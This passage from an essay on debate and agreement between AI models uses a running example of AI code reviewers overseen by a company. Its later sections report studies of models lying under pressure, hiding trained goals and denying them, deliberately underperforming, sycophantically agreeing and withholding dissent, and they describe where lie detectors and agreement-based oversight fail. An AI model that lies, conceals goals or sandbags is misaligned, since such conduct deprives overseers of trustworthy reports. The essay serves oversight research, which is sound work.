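Suppose each of five copies starts with three balls for the correct answer and two for a wrong one, so its belief in the correct answer is 0.6. On average, three of the five answers will be correct, so adding a ball for each answer gives (3 + 3)/(5 + 5), or 0.6 again. The belief rises to 0.8 if all five answers are correct and falls to 0.4 if only one is. Because the expected belief after a round equals the belief before it, belief in the correct answer is a martingale.

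The theorem applies whenever an agent's belief equals the average belief of the agents whose answers it reads. Copies that start with the same belief and read all of one another's answers meet this condition. Choi and colleagues also prove a version for agents with different beliefs, in which a measure of the whole group's belief is a martingale. In their experiments, the average accuracy of the five copies' individual answers barely changed from round to round.

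Voting, by contrast, improves on the individual answers. If each of the five copies is right with probability 0.6, a majority of their first answers is right 68.3% of the time. After one round of discussion in the urn model, this falls to 66.7%, because the copies are no better on average and, having all added the same five balls, they now tend to be wrong together. The urn model therefore predicts a small loss from debating before a vote. It doesn't account for the much larger drop in arithmetic, where five rounds of debate brought the vote below the 81.4% that a single copy scored alone, so something in those debates led the copies away from correct answers.

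### Why a flat average is bad news

Martingales appeared earlier as a mark of rationality, because Bayesians cannot predict which way their own estimates will move. But that holds from the point of view of a Bayesian who does not know the answer. An observer who knows the answer should see the Bayesian's belief in it rise, on average, whenever the Bayesian learns something.

For example, suppose a code change is equally likely to have a security hole or not, and an agent sees the result of a test that is right 80% of the time. The agent then gives the truth a probability of 0.8 in 80% of cases and 0.2 in the rest, so its average belief in the truth rises from 0.5 to 0.68. If a colleague reports the result of a second, independent test of the same quality, the average rises to about 0.76. The average rises with each test even though the agent cannot predict beforehand whether its estimate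 that there is a hole will go up or down.

In the urn model, that second kind of average stays constant, so the copies learn nothing about the question from one another. This is the right result for identical agents with identical evidence, since another copy's answer is just one more draw from a distribution they share. A perfect Bayesian who knew this would ignore the other answers and keep its belief at 0.6. The copies in the model instead treat each answer as new evidence, so their beliefs drift.

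Mathematicians call this process a Pólya urn. The share of each colour fluctuates at first, then settles at a level that depends heavily on the early draws. In the example, 32% of groups have a belief of 0.5 or less in the correct answer after the first round, although every copy began at 0.6. Two groups of identical copies could discuss the same question and settle on opposite answers by chance. If the company's reviewers have read the same files, their agreement after a discussion may be no better evidence than their first answers.

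This model of debate includes only the copies' answers, not their reasons, so it leaves out cases where one copy finds an error in another's working. However, *Epistemic Gain, Aleatoric Cost* (2026) reports that agents sometimes move to a wrong answer even when their peers' solutions contain useful information. The model also requires a fixed list of possible answers. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) points out that the theorem therefore does not carry over to creative writing, where debate may improve quality.

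### Attempts to make debate more accurate

If average accuracy stays flat because every answer gets equal weight, giving correct answers more weight should improve debate. Choi and colleagues first tested this by freezing a copy's answer as soon as it was correct. Average accuracy for the Qwen model rose to 83% after five rounds, but this method requires knowing the answers. They also tested a version that doesn't, in which each copy kept any answer that matched the majority. It scored about 76% after two rounds, slightly below the vote without debate, so it mainly recovered the accuracy that debate had lost.

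In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had each copy state its confidence from 0 to 10, and changed the urn model so that more confident answers add more balls. Suppose three copies are right with a confidence of 8 and two are wrong with a confidence of 4. The correct answer then gets 24 of the 32 new balls, or 75% instead of 60%. The researchers prove that belief in the correct answer rises on average if more confident answers are more likely to be correct. If copies were more confident when wrong, the same rule would make debate harmful. The researchers therefore used reinforcement learning to train the models to state calibrated confidence and to take account of each other's confidence.

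They also tried to start debates with a wider range of answers, by drawing ten and keeping a varied set of five. This raised the share of debates in which at least one opening answer was correct from 79% to 91% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 74% to 90% for Llama-3.1-8B. The two changes together gave these averages over six benchmarks:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary debate, five rounds | 70.3% | 66.7% |
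| Vote without debate | 74.3% | 68.5% |
| Debate with varied answers and trained confidence | 76.0% | 70.8% |

The gain over voting is about two points, and some of it may come from the training itself. When Zhu and colleagues kept the varied answers but trained the models only to pick the best answer, without rewarding calibrated confidence, the averages were 74.0% and 70.0%. Rewarding calibrated confidence therefore seems to matter, more for Qwen than for Llama. The evidence that variety helps is weaker. The proof assumes that debates with more distinct opening answers succeed at least as often, but in ordinary debates the correlation between variety and improvement was only 0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama.

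Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, add the missing reasoning to the urn model. After reading the others' answers, an agent also adds balls according to its own private critique of them. Let δ be the critique's advantage, meaning the number of balls it adds for the correct answer beyond what the agent's existing belief would have added. Then

expected new belief = old belief + δ / (number of balls after the update).

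In the five-copy example, suppose the critique adds one ball, which is for the correct answer 80% of the time. The expected belief rises from 0.600 to 0.618 in the first round and to 0.629 in the second. Each round adds less because the urn already holds more balls. The copies' answers also become more alike, which weakens the final vote. If the correlation between any two of five answers is 0.5, a vote among them is about as reliable as one among 1.7 independent answers. The theory predicts that debate helps at first and that accuracy then stalls or declines, as happened on three of the four benchmarks the researchers used.

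To improve the critique, Liu and colleagues had a model answer a mathematics problem several times, showed it a solution with its most common answer beside one with its second most common, and rewarded it for then answering correctly. The gain from one round of debate, compared with a vote among the same model's first answers, changed as follows:

| Model | After ordinary training | After training on debates |
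|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +0.8 points | +1.7 points |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.1 points | +3.5 points |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.6 points | +4.9 points |

These are averages over four sets of competition-style problems, and the large gains come from the smaller sets. On the largest, with 500 problems, Qwen3-8B gained only 0.2 points. Debate also uses more answers than the vote it is compared with, since five copies each answer twice, for a total of ten. A vote over 32 answers from the same trained model (four on the largest set) averaged 65.0%, against 61.6% for debate. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which debate between copies often failed to beat voting with the same amount of computation.

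Another approach is to hold a discussion only when it is likely to help. In *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) discuss Choi's theorem alongside one by Hu and colleagues, who proved that debate can beat voting if at least one opening answer fits the correct idea better than any wrong one. In their system, a leader answers alone, then consults other agents one at a time if the probabilities of its own words suggest that it is unsure. With Gemini 2.0 Flash on 500 mathematics problems, the system scored 87.2%, compared with 86.4% for a vote of seven and 74.8% for ordinary debate. It solved only four more problems than the vote, but used about a fifth as many tokens as the vote and a tenth as many as the debate.

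These experiments used small or older models, so the exact figures may not hold for the strongest current ones. But the results all support the explanation that discussion between copies raises accuracy when something distinguishes correct answers from incorrect ones, such as calibrated confidence or a sound critique, which repeating the exchange does not provide by itself.

### Agents that know different things

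Even perfect reasoners can learn from each other's messages when they hold different evidence. How much they learn depends on the form of the messages. In the example with three hidden numbers from Shi and colleagues, Alice sees b₁ and b₃ and Bob sees b₂. If they exchange only their chosen actions, they end up with the wrong action in a quarter of cases.

One of those cases is b₁ = +1, b₂ = −1 and b₃ = +1, where both settle on action 1. If they exchange probabilities instead, they have a different conversation:

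| Speaker | Probability that action 1 is correct | What the speaker has worked out |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.70 | b₁ is +1, which adds 0.20 to 0.50 |
| Bob | 0.55 | Alice's 0.70 shows that b₁ is +1, and his own b₂ of −1 takes away 0.15 |
| Alice | 0.45 | Bob's lower number shows that b₂ is −1, so the last term takes away 0.10 |

Alice now recommends the other action, as she would have done if she had seen all three numbers. This works because each possible probability corresponds to only one combination of the terms revealed so far. The average probability that the speaker gives to the action that proves correct rises from 50% before the conversation to 58%, 62.5% and 64.5% after the first, second and third messages. For copies with identical information, this average does not rise.

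The conversation fails if the numbers are distorted. Shi and colleagues consider two faults common in language models, misplaced confidence and a tendency to echo the previous speaker. They write a distorted report as

0.5 + c(p − 0.5) + λ(r − 0.5),

where p is the speaker's real estimate and r is the previous speaker's report. A c above 1 makes the speaker overconfident, a c below 1 makes it underconfident, and a positive λ pulls its report towards the previous one. Suppose Bob has c = 0.5 and λ = 1. His real estimate is 0.55, but after Alice's 0.70 he reports 0.725. Alice expects either 0.85 or 0.55 from him, takes 0.725 for the nearer of the two, and wrongly concludes that b₂ is +1. Her next estimate is 0.95 for an action that has only a 45% chance of being correct. Neither of them has lied about their evidence or made an error in arithmetic, apart from Bob's habit of leaning towards Alice.

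Bob's reports can be corrected using past records. After Alice says 0.70, Bob reports either 0.725 or 0.875, and action 1 is correct 55% of the time after the lower number and 85% after the higher one. Anyone who knows these rates can recover his real estimate from his report. The correction must account for both Alice's number and Bob's, so the researchers aim for conversation calibration, which requires each party's probabilities to be right for each value of the other's last report.

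They tested this on small networks trained to solve the shared mazes. When they distorted the networks' probabilities with both faults, success fell from round to round. Correcting each report using the previous one restored nearly all the lost performance. The same kind of correction produced the language models' gains in the mazes.

In a further experiment, the researchers ran each agent ten times and passed on the share of runs that chose each move instead of the agent's stated probabilities. For GPT-4.1-mini, this worked about as well as correcting the stated probabilities. For GPT-5.4-nano, it worked no better than using the uncorrected probabilities, because the model's runs agreed with each other far more often than they were right. An overseer who uses repeated sampling instead of stated confidence may therefore only replace one calibration problem with another.

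Even with corrections, the language models did far worse than the small networks trained on mazes. Shi and colleagues suggest that the models knew little about such mazes, that their stated probabilities may have contained little information to recover, and that they may not have reasoned well about the probabilities they received. Agents that passed on their full responses failed almost completely. That result deserves some weight because the software company does the same when it pastes one reviewer's answer and reasoning into the other's context. But it comes from only two models and one puzzle, and code reviewers may find each other's explanations easier to use than descriptions of a half-hidden maze.

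### Failing to agree on an arbitrary number

Models can also fail to converge when no answer is better than another. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, gave each agent in a group a random number between 0 and 50 and asked the group to settle on any one of those numbers. In each round, every agent saw what the others had proposed, made its own proposal and voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two thirds of the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds.

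If every agent simply adopted the lowest number proposed, all would agree in the next round. Yet only 41.6% of the 600 games without saboteurs ended in a valid agreement. Qwen3-14B, the larger of the two models, succeeded in 67.4% of its games, and Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Groups of four succeeded more often than groups of sixteen (46.6% against 33.3%). Most failed games ran out of time.

Agents did worse when their instructions warned that some of them might be malicious, although none were. Qwen3-14B's success rate was 59.1% with the warning and 75.4% without it, and agents without the warning took about half as long to settle. A company that tells its reviewers to watch for deception could therefore cause some of the disagreement it then treats as suspicious.

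In some of these failures, the agents might have agreed on a number but not voted to stop. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) removed the vote and checked only whether all the agents held the same number at the end. Fifteen copies of a very small model, Llama-3.2-3B, agreed in 70% to 90% of games without saboteurs, depending on the temperature. In another set of ten games, the copies agreed in six, but they agreed in all ten when the researchers narrowed the choice by hiding the six highest and six lowest proposals from every agent.

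Aumann's theorem doesn't apply to this game, because the agents are choosing a number rather than estimating a fact. But agents in a real discussion also have to keep track of what others have said and respond to it consistently. Stronger models would probably do better, as the gap between the two Qwen models suggests.

### What a failure to converge is worth as evidence

These failure rates limit what the company can infer when two reviewers do not converge. Suppose it initially puts a 10% probability on one of them being dishonest, and honest reviewers fail to converge 58.4% of the time, as the honest groups did in the number game. Even if a dishonest reviewer always prevented agreement, a failure to converge would raise that probability only to 16%. If honest reviewers failed 24.6% of the time, as the larger Qwen model did without the warning, the probability would rise to 31%. The company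 therefore needs to know how often its own reviewers fail to converge on tasks where neither has a reason to mislead.

A failure is better evidence that the discussion did not pass on what each side knew. GPT-5.4-nano could solve most of the mazes alone with the whole map, so pairs that failed with half a map each were losing information when they communicated. The company can run a similar check by giving all the files to a fresh copy. If that copy is as uncertain as the two reviewers were, better communication would probably not have resolved the question.

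The remaining disagreement can also be useful. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) examined 1,754 debates between three agents on questions with known answers. After two rounds, the majority was right in 74.3% of the debates and a dissenting minority was right in another 10.0%, so when the majority was wrong, a dissenter was right about 39% of the time. Making the agents keep talking until they all agreed could have lost those correct answers, particularly if the dissenters publicly adopted the majority's answer while still giving their own in private.

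## Does persistent disagreement show that a model is dishonest?

A model that gives the majority's answer in public and a different one in private has ended a disagreement by making a false report. People more often suspect that two parties who keep disagreeing can't both be honest. Cowen and Hanson made the best-known case for that suspicion, though they used "dishonest" in an unusual sense.

### Cowen and Hanson's argument

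In ordinary use, a disagreement is honest if each side respects the other's abilities and says what it thinks. Cowen and Hanson instead call a disagreement dishonest when its main cause is that the disputants systematically break standards of rationality that they profess and hold others to. People can be dishonest in this sense while sincerely believing what they say.

In "Are Disagreements Honest?", Cowen and Hanson start from the agreement theorems, which leave truth-seekers few ways to disagree knowingly. They reject plain lying as the usual explanation for disagreement, because most people feel sure that they believe what they say, and it is hard to see how so many could be wrong about that. Ignorance of the theorems doesn't explain it either, since people who learn about them keep disagreeing. Faulty reasoning would not be enough if each person had a "rational core" that corrected for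 it, as a chief executive might correct for biased reports from staff. The remaining possible explanation is that people have different priors.

People can form opinions on far more topics than human DNA has bits, so they can't inherit a separate prior for each one. But they could inherit a general belief that they reason better than others. Mood and framing randomly affect first impressions, and these random effects, combined with that belief, could produce an unlimited number of disputes.

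Suppose John believes, without evidence, that he reasons better than Mary, and accepts that he would have believed the reverse if he had been Mary. His prior violates what Cowen and Hanson call indexical independence. Eyesight or training may help predict who is right about a car, but the fact that "I" am John should not. People seem to accept this when they criticise others, for example when they object to a judge hearing a case in which he has an interest. Yet they favour themselves in the same way and deceive themselves about it, so Cowen and Hanson tentatively conclude that most human disagreements are dishonest.

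A commenter at Econlib (2015) objected that the argument shows only that most debaters have different priors. Cowen and Hanson could accept this, because their charge concerns how people judge such priors in others. Their argument is weaker on the standards people use in these judgments, which they infer from common complaints. They also estimate that if one academic in 10,000 met these standards, and each academic had 1,000 long conversations, about ten pairs among two million academics should have stopped disagreeing dishonestly. They know of no such pairs, but ten would be easy to miss.

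### Which steps apply to models?

Cowen and Hanson ruled out plain lying as an explanation for disagreement between people by relying on people's impressions of their own sincerity. That argument carries over poorly to models, so an overseer can't rule out lying as easily. Developers train models partly to please the people who use or rate them, which can reward an agreeable answer over an accurate one. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, found that models under pressure often contradicted the answers they had given to neutral questions.

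The step about DNA doesn't apply to AI models either. A large model's weights can store detailed opinions on a great many topics, so two different models can disagree about any of them without either rating its own judgment highly. Copies of one model have the same weights, so differences in stored opinions can't explain disagreement between them.

Some models favour themselves, even though they may have no self-image to protect. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that models overwhelmingly paired positive words with their own names, companies and chief executives in word-association tests. This preference could bias models from rival companies when they disagree about which of them reasons better. But it would push two copies of the same model in the same direction, so it can't explain why they disagree.

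Copies of a model could disagree because each is attached to its own earlier answer. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then told it another model's accuracy and, usually, that model's answer, and let it choose again. It changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first choice and 32.5% when they hid it. Two copies that each stick to a visible first answer would behave rather like John and Mary. But the model also gave opposing advice more weight than it should under Bayes' rule, which would tend to end disagreements.

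The company could test its reviewers for dishonesty in Cowen and Hanson's sense by asking each one how much weight two equally good reviewers should give each other's estimates, then checking whether it follows its own answer. A reviewer that recommends equal weight but barely changes its estimate after seeing the other's violates its own stated standard. This would not show that the reviewer had lied, in the sense of stating something it took to be false, and lying is usually what worries an overseer.

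### Beliefs and reports

Aumann's theorem limits how far apart beliefs can be, but the company sees only reports. Neither of the following cases contradicts the theorem. Suppose both reviewers privately put the chance of a security hole at 0.35, but one reports 0.75 because its training rewarded alarming reports. The reports differ by 0.40 although the beliefs are the same. Suppose instead that the beliefs are 0.75 and 0.35, and the second reviewer reports 0.75 to please the first. The company then sees agreement.

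A listener can correct a distortion it knows about, such as a reviewer's habit of adding 0.2 to every estimate. Distortions do damage when the listener doesn't know about them, or can't reverse them because the reviewer gives the same number whatever it believes.

A slight suspicion of lying can justify only a slight difference in belief, as Cowen and Hanson argued about John and Mary. But a liar can state a number that is any distance from what it believes.

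### What a speaker with different aims can convey

Even a listener who knows a speaker's aims may learn little from what the speaker says. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed what economists now call cheap talk. An informed sender gives a message that does not itself affect either party's payoff, and a receiver then takes an action that affects them both. In equilibrium, when neither can do better by changing strategy alone, the sender divides the range of possibilities into intervals and in effect reports only which interval contains the truth. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, corrected mistakes in the proof and confirmed the theorem.

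For example, suppose every risk from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The company's loss is the square of the distance between its action and the true risk. The reviewer's loss is the square of the distance between that action and a point 0.1 above the true risk, and the company knows this. If the company took exact numbers at face value, a reviewer that measured a risk of 0.5 would report 0.6. The company would then discount the reports, and the reviewer would inflate them further.

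This reviewer can credibly convey only whether the risk is below or above 0.3. The company then acts on the middle of that range, 0.15 or 0.65. When the risk is exactly 0.3, the reviewer would like the company to act on 0.4, which is equally far from both, so the reviewer has no reason to prefer either message. With a bias of only 0.02, the reviewer could convey five levels of risk, and with a bias of 0.25 or more, it could convey nothing.

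Coarse messages can exaggerate a disagreement or hide one. Two such reviewers that estimate the risk at 0.29 and 0.31 would send different messages, and the company would act on numbers 0.50 apart. If they estimated it at 0.35 and 0.95, they would send the same message.

This result is less useful where the company can check what a speaker says. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models of communication in which speakers can withhold information but can't lie, because the listener can verify what they say. In code review, the company can't check a bare estimate of 0.8, but it can check a claim that a certain function accepts unsigned payments, so it should ask its reviewers for checkable claims as well as probabilities.

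### Why disagreement is weak evidence of lying

Honest models often disagree, so disagreement does little to identify liars. Suppose that 1% of pairs of reviewers include a dishonest model, and that disagreement persists in 40% of those pairs and 30% of the others. Out of 10,000 pairs, the company would see:

| Pairs | Keep disagreeing | Agree | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model is dishonest | 40 | 60 | 100 |
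| Both are honest | 2,970 | 6,930 | 9,900 |

Of the 3,010 pairs that keep disagreeing, 40 include a dishonest model. Persistent disagreement therefore raises the probability that a pair includes one from 1% to about 1.3%. A company that investigated every such pair would examine 2,970 honest pairs and miss 60 of the 100 dishonest ones.

After the first few disagreements, the company learns very little from another one about whether a model is dishonest. Two honest models with different priors will disagree about similar code again and again, so the disagreements are not independent evidence. If they were, about 16 in a row would raise the probability of dishonesty to 50%.

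Persistent disagreement can raise or lower the probability of dishonesty, depending on how dishonest models behave. If they usually avoid conflict, so that disagreement persists in only 20% of their pairs, seeing it lowers the probability of dishonesty from 1% to about 0.7%.

### Dishonesty that looks like agreement

Models probably make some false statements by agreeing with users who are wrong. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, studied twelve open models as users pressed them to accept false claims. In each model, many of the same attention heads (components that pass information between words) responded to false statements both when the model was assessing a claim and when it faced a user who believed it. When Pandey switched off these shared heads in one small model, the rate at which it agreed with users' errors rose from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy in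 judging facts barely changed, from 69% to 70%. The heads seem to help the model avoid agreeing with false claims rather than help it recognise them.

The experiment makes it less likely that these models agreed only because they had missed the error. But an internal signal that a claim is false doesn't prove an intention to deceive, and Pandey doesn't claim that it does. The company would see the two parties agree, and the answer itself wouldn't reveal the signal.

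Groups can put similar pressure on a model. *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld* (Mansuri, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared what models said in discussions with their private answers. In the main task, five copies of a model formed a hiring panel and chose between two candidates. A briefing given to all five favoured the weaker candidate, but their private notes, taken together, favoured the stronger one. In each of three rounds, every copy published a recommendation and could share one private note. The researchers also asked each copy separately for an answer that the others would never see.

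They estimated three rates:

- **Withholding, c.** Among agents whose previous private answer differed from the visible majority's, the share that publicly stated the majority's answer.
- **Internalisation, a.** Among those agents, the share whose private answer in the same round also matched the majority's.
- **Net correction, γ.** The rate at which agents who see dissent change from a wrong answer to the right one, minus the rate at which they change from right to wrong.

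These rates determine whether a small minority with the right answer can win over a group that is nearly all wrong. In each round, open dissent enlarges the minority in proportion to (1 − c)γ, while agents who state the majority's answer and come to hold it shrink the minority in proportion to ca. The minority grows if the gain is larger than the loss, which means that c must be below

c* = γ/(γ + a).

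If γ is 0.6 and a is 0.5, the threshold is 0.6/1.1, or about 0.55. With c = 0.4, the minority grows by about 16% a round at first, and with c = 0.7 it shrinks by about 17%. If agents never internalise what they say, a is zero and the threshold is 1, so private dissent survives and the group can recover unless everyone withholds it.

The researchers tested nine models with three sets of instructions. One told agents to answer honestly even if everyone else disagreed, one said nothing about dissent, and one told them that the team valued agreement and that contradicting it had negative consequences. Withholding rose with the pressure to conform. The further it rose above a team's threshold, the less discussion improved on a vote taken beforehand. Two of three other task sets showed the same pattern, and results on the third were unclear.

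Reasoning models withheld less but still stayed above their thresholds, because they internalised the majority's answer more often. The researchers turned reasoning off or down to its lowest setting in six models. This had no consistent effect on withholding, but net correction rose and discussion helped more in all six. With reasoning on, models also tended to share the notes that supported their own answers and leave out those that contradicted them. A group can therefore reach a wrong consensus even if every agent says what it thinks.

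"Withholding" in this study covers more than concealed dissent. It includes rounds in which an agent's private answer also changed, perhaps because new evidence persuaded it. In a follow-up experiment with four models, Mansuri and colleagues replaced every public answer with the agent's private one. This made discussion more useful only for GPT-4o-mini, the oldest of the four. The other three, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, already gave matching public and private answers. The researchers caution that a private answer is a measurement and may not reflect what a model believes. Their estimate of internalisation changed when they asked for both answers in one reply instead of two.

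*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) reports much higher rates of conformity. In each simulated discussion, 16 of 20 agents were told to privately oppose a policy. Across eight models, an average of 64% to 94% of these dissenters did not oppose it in public. The prompt also told them that they wanted to fit in and gave them reasons to think they were in the minority. Without those two parts, conformity was still 52% to 92%. But YS counted neutral statements as conformity, and the agents were acting out assigned opinions, so the experiment is better evidence of how models play reluctant conformists than of how often they hide their own conclusions.

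The company can compare its reviewers' public and private answers. If a reviewer gives 0.75 in the shared transcript but 0.35 when asked separately with the same files, the reviewers' agreement is unreliable, whether or not 0.35 is a belief. Matching answers would make concealed dissent less likely, though both reviewers could still share a mistake.

### Telling a false statement from a mistake

A wrong answer is a lie only if the model believed something else. Ren and colleagues tested for lies by asking a model about the same fact with different prompts. One prompt gave the model a reason to say something false, such as a request for a misleading press statement, and several neutral prompts asked without that pressure. They counted the pressured answer as a lie if the neutral answers were consistent and contradicted it. If the neutral answers conflicted, they recorded that the model had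 no belief.

The company could apply this method to a code change that does have a security hole, by asking for a verdict first neutrally and then with a note that managers want to release the code today:

| Neutral answers | Answer under pressure | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Hole | No hole | False statement |
| No hole | No hole | Mistake |
| No hole | Hole | False statement that happens to be true |
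| Inconsistent | Either | No settled belief |

The pressure must not include evidence about the right answer. If the note said that an outside auditor had approved the code, a reviewer could honestly change its answer. Ren and colleagues avoided prompts of this kind. Among the models they tested, those trained with more computing power were more accurate but not more honest. These scores are from early 2025 and are weak evidence about current models, but accuracy and honesty still need separate tests.

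Researchers have also tried to detect lies directly. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) point out that a model fine-tuned to say the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. They found little evidence that earlier test models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding, so they trained 13 models with hidden behaviours, such as deliberately doing badly at mathematics. They used only denials where the model's written reasoning showed that it knew the truth.

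Three of their four detectors did not read this reasoning. These three had median balanced accuracies of 0.81 to 0.85 on lies that a prompt had asked models to tell, where 0.5 is chance, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on lies that models had been trained to tell. A judge that read the reasoning scored 0.82, but the researchers had selected lies that were visible there, which favoured the judge. They concluded that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

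A few months later, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, got better results with probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. They trained the probes on about 153,000 conversations and tested them on eight models with hidden goals, seven of which came from the earlier study. The text alone can't separate true denials from false ones, because two models might deny the same goal in the same words when only one of them has it. For five of the eight models, the probes scored a false denial higher than a true one between 90.4% and 99.7% of the time. For the other three, they did so 83%, 81% and 63% of the time. Asking a model whether it had answered truthfully, and measuring the probability that it would admit to a falsehood, worked about as well as the probes.

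In the best case, a probe caught 94% of false denials and wrongly flagged 2% of true ones. If 1% of a reviewer's statements were lies and the probe worked as well on them, a flag would be far more informative than a persistent disagreement, but a flagged statement would still have only about a 32% chance of being a lie.

The best-case model also shows why a lie can be hard to define. The researchers trained it to steer business customers towards a fictional company and then deny doing so, but to behave normally with users of the free service. When free users asked about the goal, the model denied having it, and the probe rarely flagged these denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that in this role the model may "believe" that it has no such goal. If so, to find out whether a statement was a lie, an overseer has to test the model in the context where it made the statement.

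## What does agreement between models hide?

Neither testing for lies nor comparing answers catches a mistake that two honest models share. Suppose the software company has two different models check every code change, and an engineer reviews only the changes on which they disagree. If both models call a dangerous change safe, the engineer does not review it.

False agreement happens when two models accept the same false claim, in this case "this change is safe". It can happen when a model withholds dissent, but also when both models report exactly what they have worked out.

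### Two error rates and a correlation

Let p₁ be the share of dangerous changes that the first model calls safe, p₂ the same share for the second, and ρ the correlation between their errors. A positive ρ means that the two models tend to miss the same changes. From the definition of correlation, Gorbett and colleagues derive

false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is what the correlation adds. If the first model misses 10% of dangerous changes, the second misses 5%, and their errors are independent, then 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.5%, of dangerous changes get past both. If the first model also misses every change the second one misses, 5% get past both. The correlation is then about 0.69, the highest these error rates allow.

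| Out of 1,000 dangerous changes | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.3 | Full overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models miss the hole | 5 | 25 | 50 |
| The models disagree | 140 | 100 | 50 |
| Both models find the hole | 855 | 875 | 900 |

Each model is equally accurate in all three columns, but the number of holes that reach customers varies tenfold. The pair that disagrees least also lets the most holes through, so a company that chose the reviewers who agreed most often would choose the worst pair.

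### Better models, more similar mistakes

Models' errors are far from independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and the other with 349. When two models on the first leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, while picking among the wrong options at random would have given 33%. On the second, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some overlap is expected because one wrong option is often more tempting than the rest. But one model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time when both were wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

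Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after controlling for company and architecture.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions, so a high rate of matching answers may mean little. Their measure is

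(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

which is zero for unrelated models and about 0.47 if chance agreement is 0.81 and the models match on 90% of questions. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in its band. Similarity rose with accuracy. Harder questions produced only slightly more similar answers, so difficulty does not explain much of the trend.

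Better models can still produce less false agreement in total. Suppose two models each miss 20% of holes with a correlation of 0.2, and two better ones each miss 5% with a correlation of 0.5. By the formula, false agreement falls from 7.2% to 2.6%. But the share of each model's misses that the other repeats rises from 36% to about 53%, so comparing the better models' answers reveals a smaller proportion of their misses.

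Shared errors also distort how models grade each other. A judge that makes the same error as the model it is grading will mark the wrong answer as correct, and Kim and colleagues found that this led judges to overrate models less accurate than themselves. In an example from Goel and colleagues, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored ten points higher on a multiple-choice version of the questions. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* also links shared failures to judges approving too many wrong answers.

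Some evidence points the other way. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) measured how far models' responses deviated from a standard on 62 tasks. One group of leading models had nearly the same pattern of deviations, with an average correlation of 0.90, but the Claude and Gemini models, which deviated least, had a correlation of only 0.12. That result may not carry over to other tasks. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which studied models as judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most highly correlated errors of all 36 pairs, at 0.60.

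### How many opinions a panel contains

If two reviewers share errors, the company might add seven more. The value of doing so depends on how much an average of their verdicts would vary. For n judges whose errors each have variance v, and where every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of the average error is

v(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

The average of m independent judges has variance v/m. Setting the two equal gives the panel's effective size:

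m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Kohli had nine models from seven companies choose the better of two responses, and found an average correlation of 0.44 among them. The nine models were therefore equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.44), or 1.99, independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that number above 1/0.44, or about 2.3.

On a harder task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, the correlation was 0.39 and the effective size was 2.18. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. Simulated judges with the same individual error rates but independent errors were right about 94% of the time as a panel. When all nine real judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. Asking the models to write out their reasoning raised the correlation to 0.46.

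Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, but some of the sentences were ambiguous, so a few of these "errors" may be defensible readings. People also share errors on such questions. Kohli estimates that ten people on these tasks were equivalent to about four to six independent people, roughly twice the figure for the nine models.

More recent work suggests that enlarging the panel further gains little. Li, Yu and Li (2026) found in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* that 32 models counted as only 2.0 to 2.2 votes on whether an answer was right. The same panel counted as 4.2 to 6.5 people when they measured the variety of its deviations from human opinion. In panels of five or seven models, replacing one or two of the most accurate models with less accurate but more unusual ones increased that variety by 25% to 56% and slightly improved the panel's accuracy.

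An effective size calculated from pairs of models can also make a panel look safer than it is, because it does not count the questions that every model gets wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), which examined 67 models, points out that no method of choosing among their answers can succeed on those questions. On open-ended mathematics and code, estimates based on correlations between pairs understated how often all the models failed by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3. On multiple-choice questions, the models almost never all failed, perhaps because with so many models one of them will usually pick the right letter.

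### Certifying shared errors without an answer key

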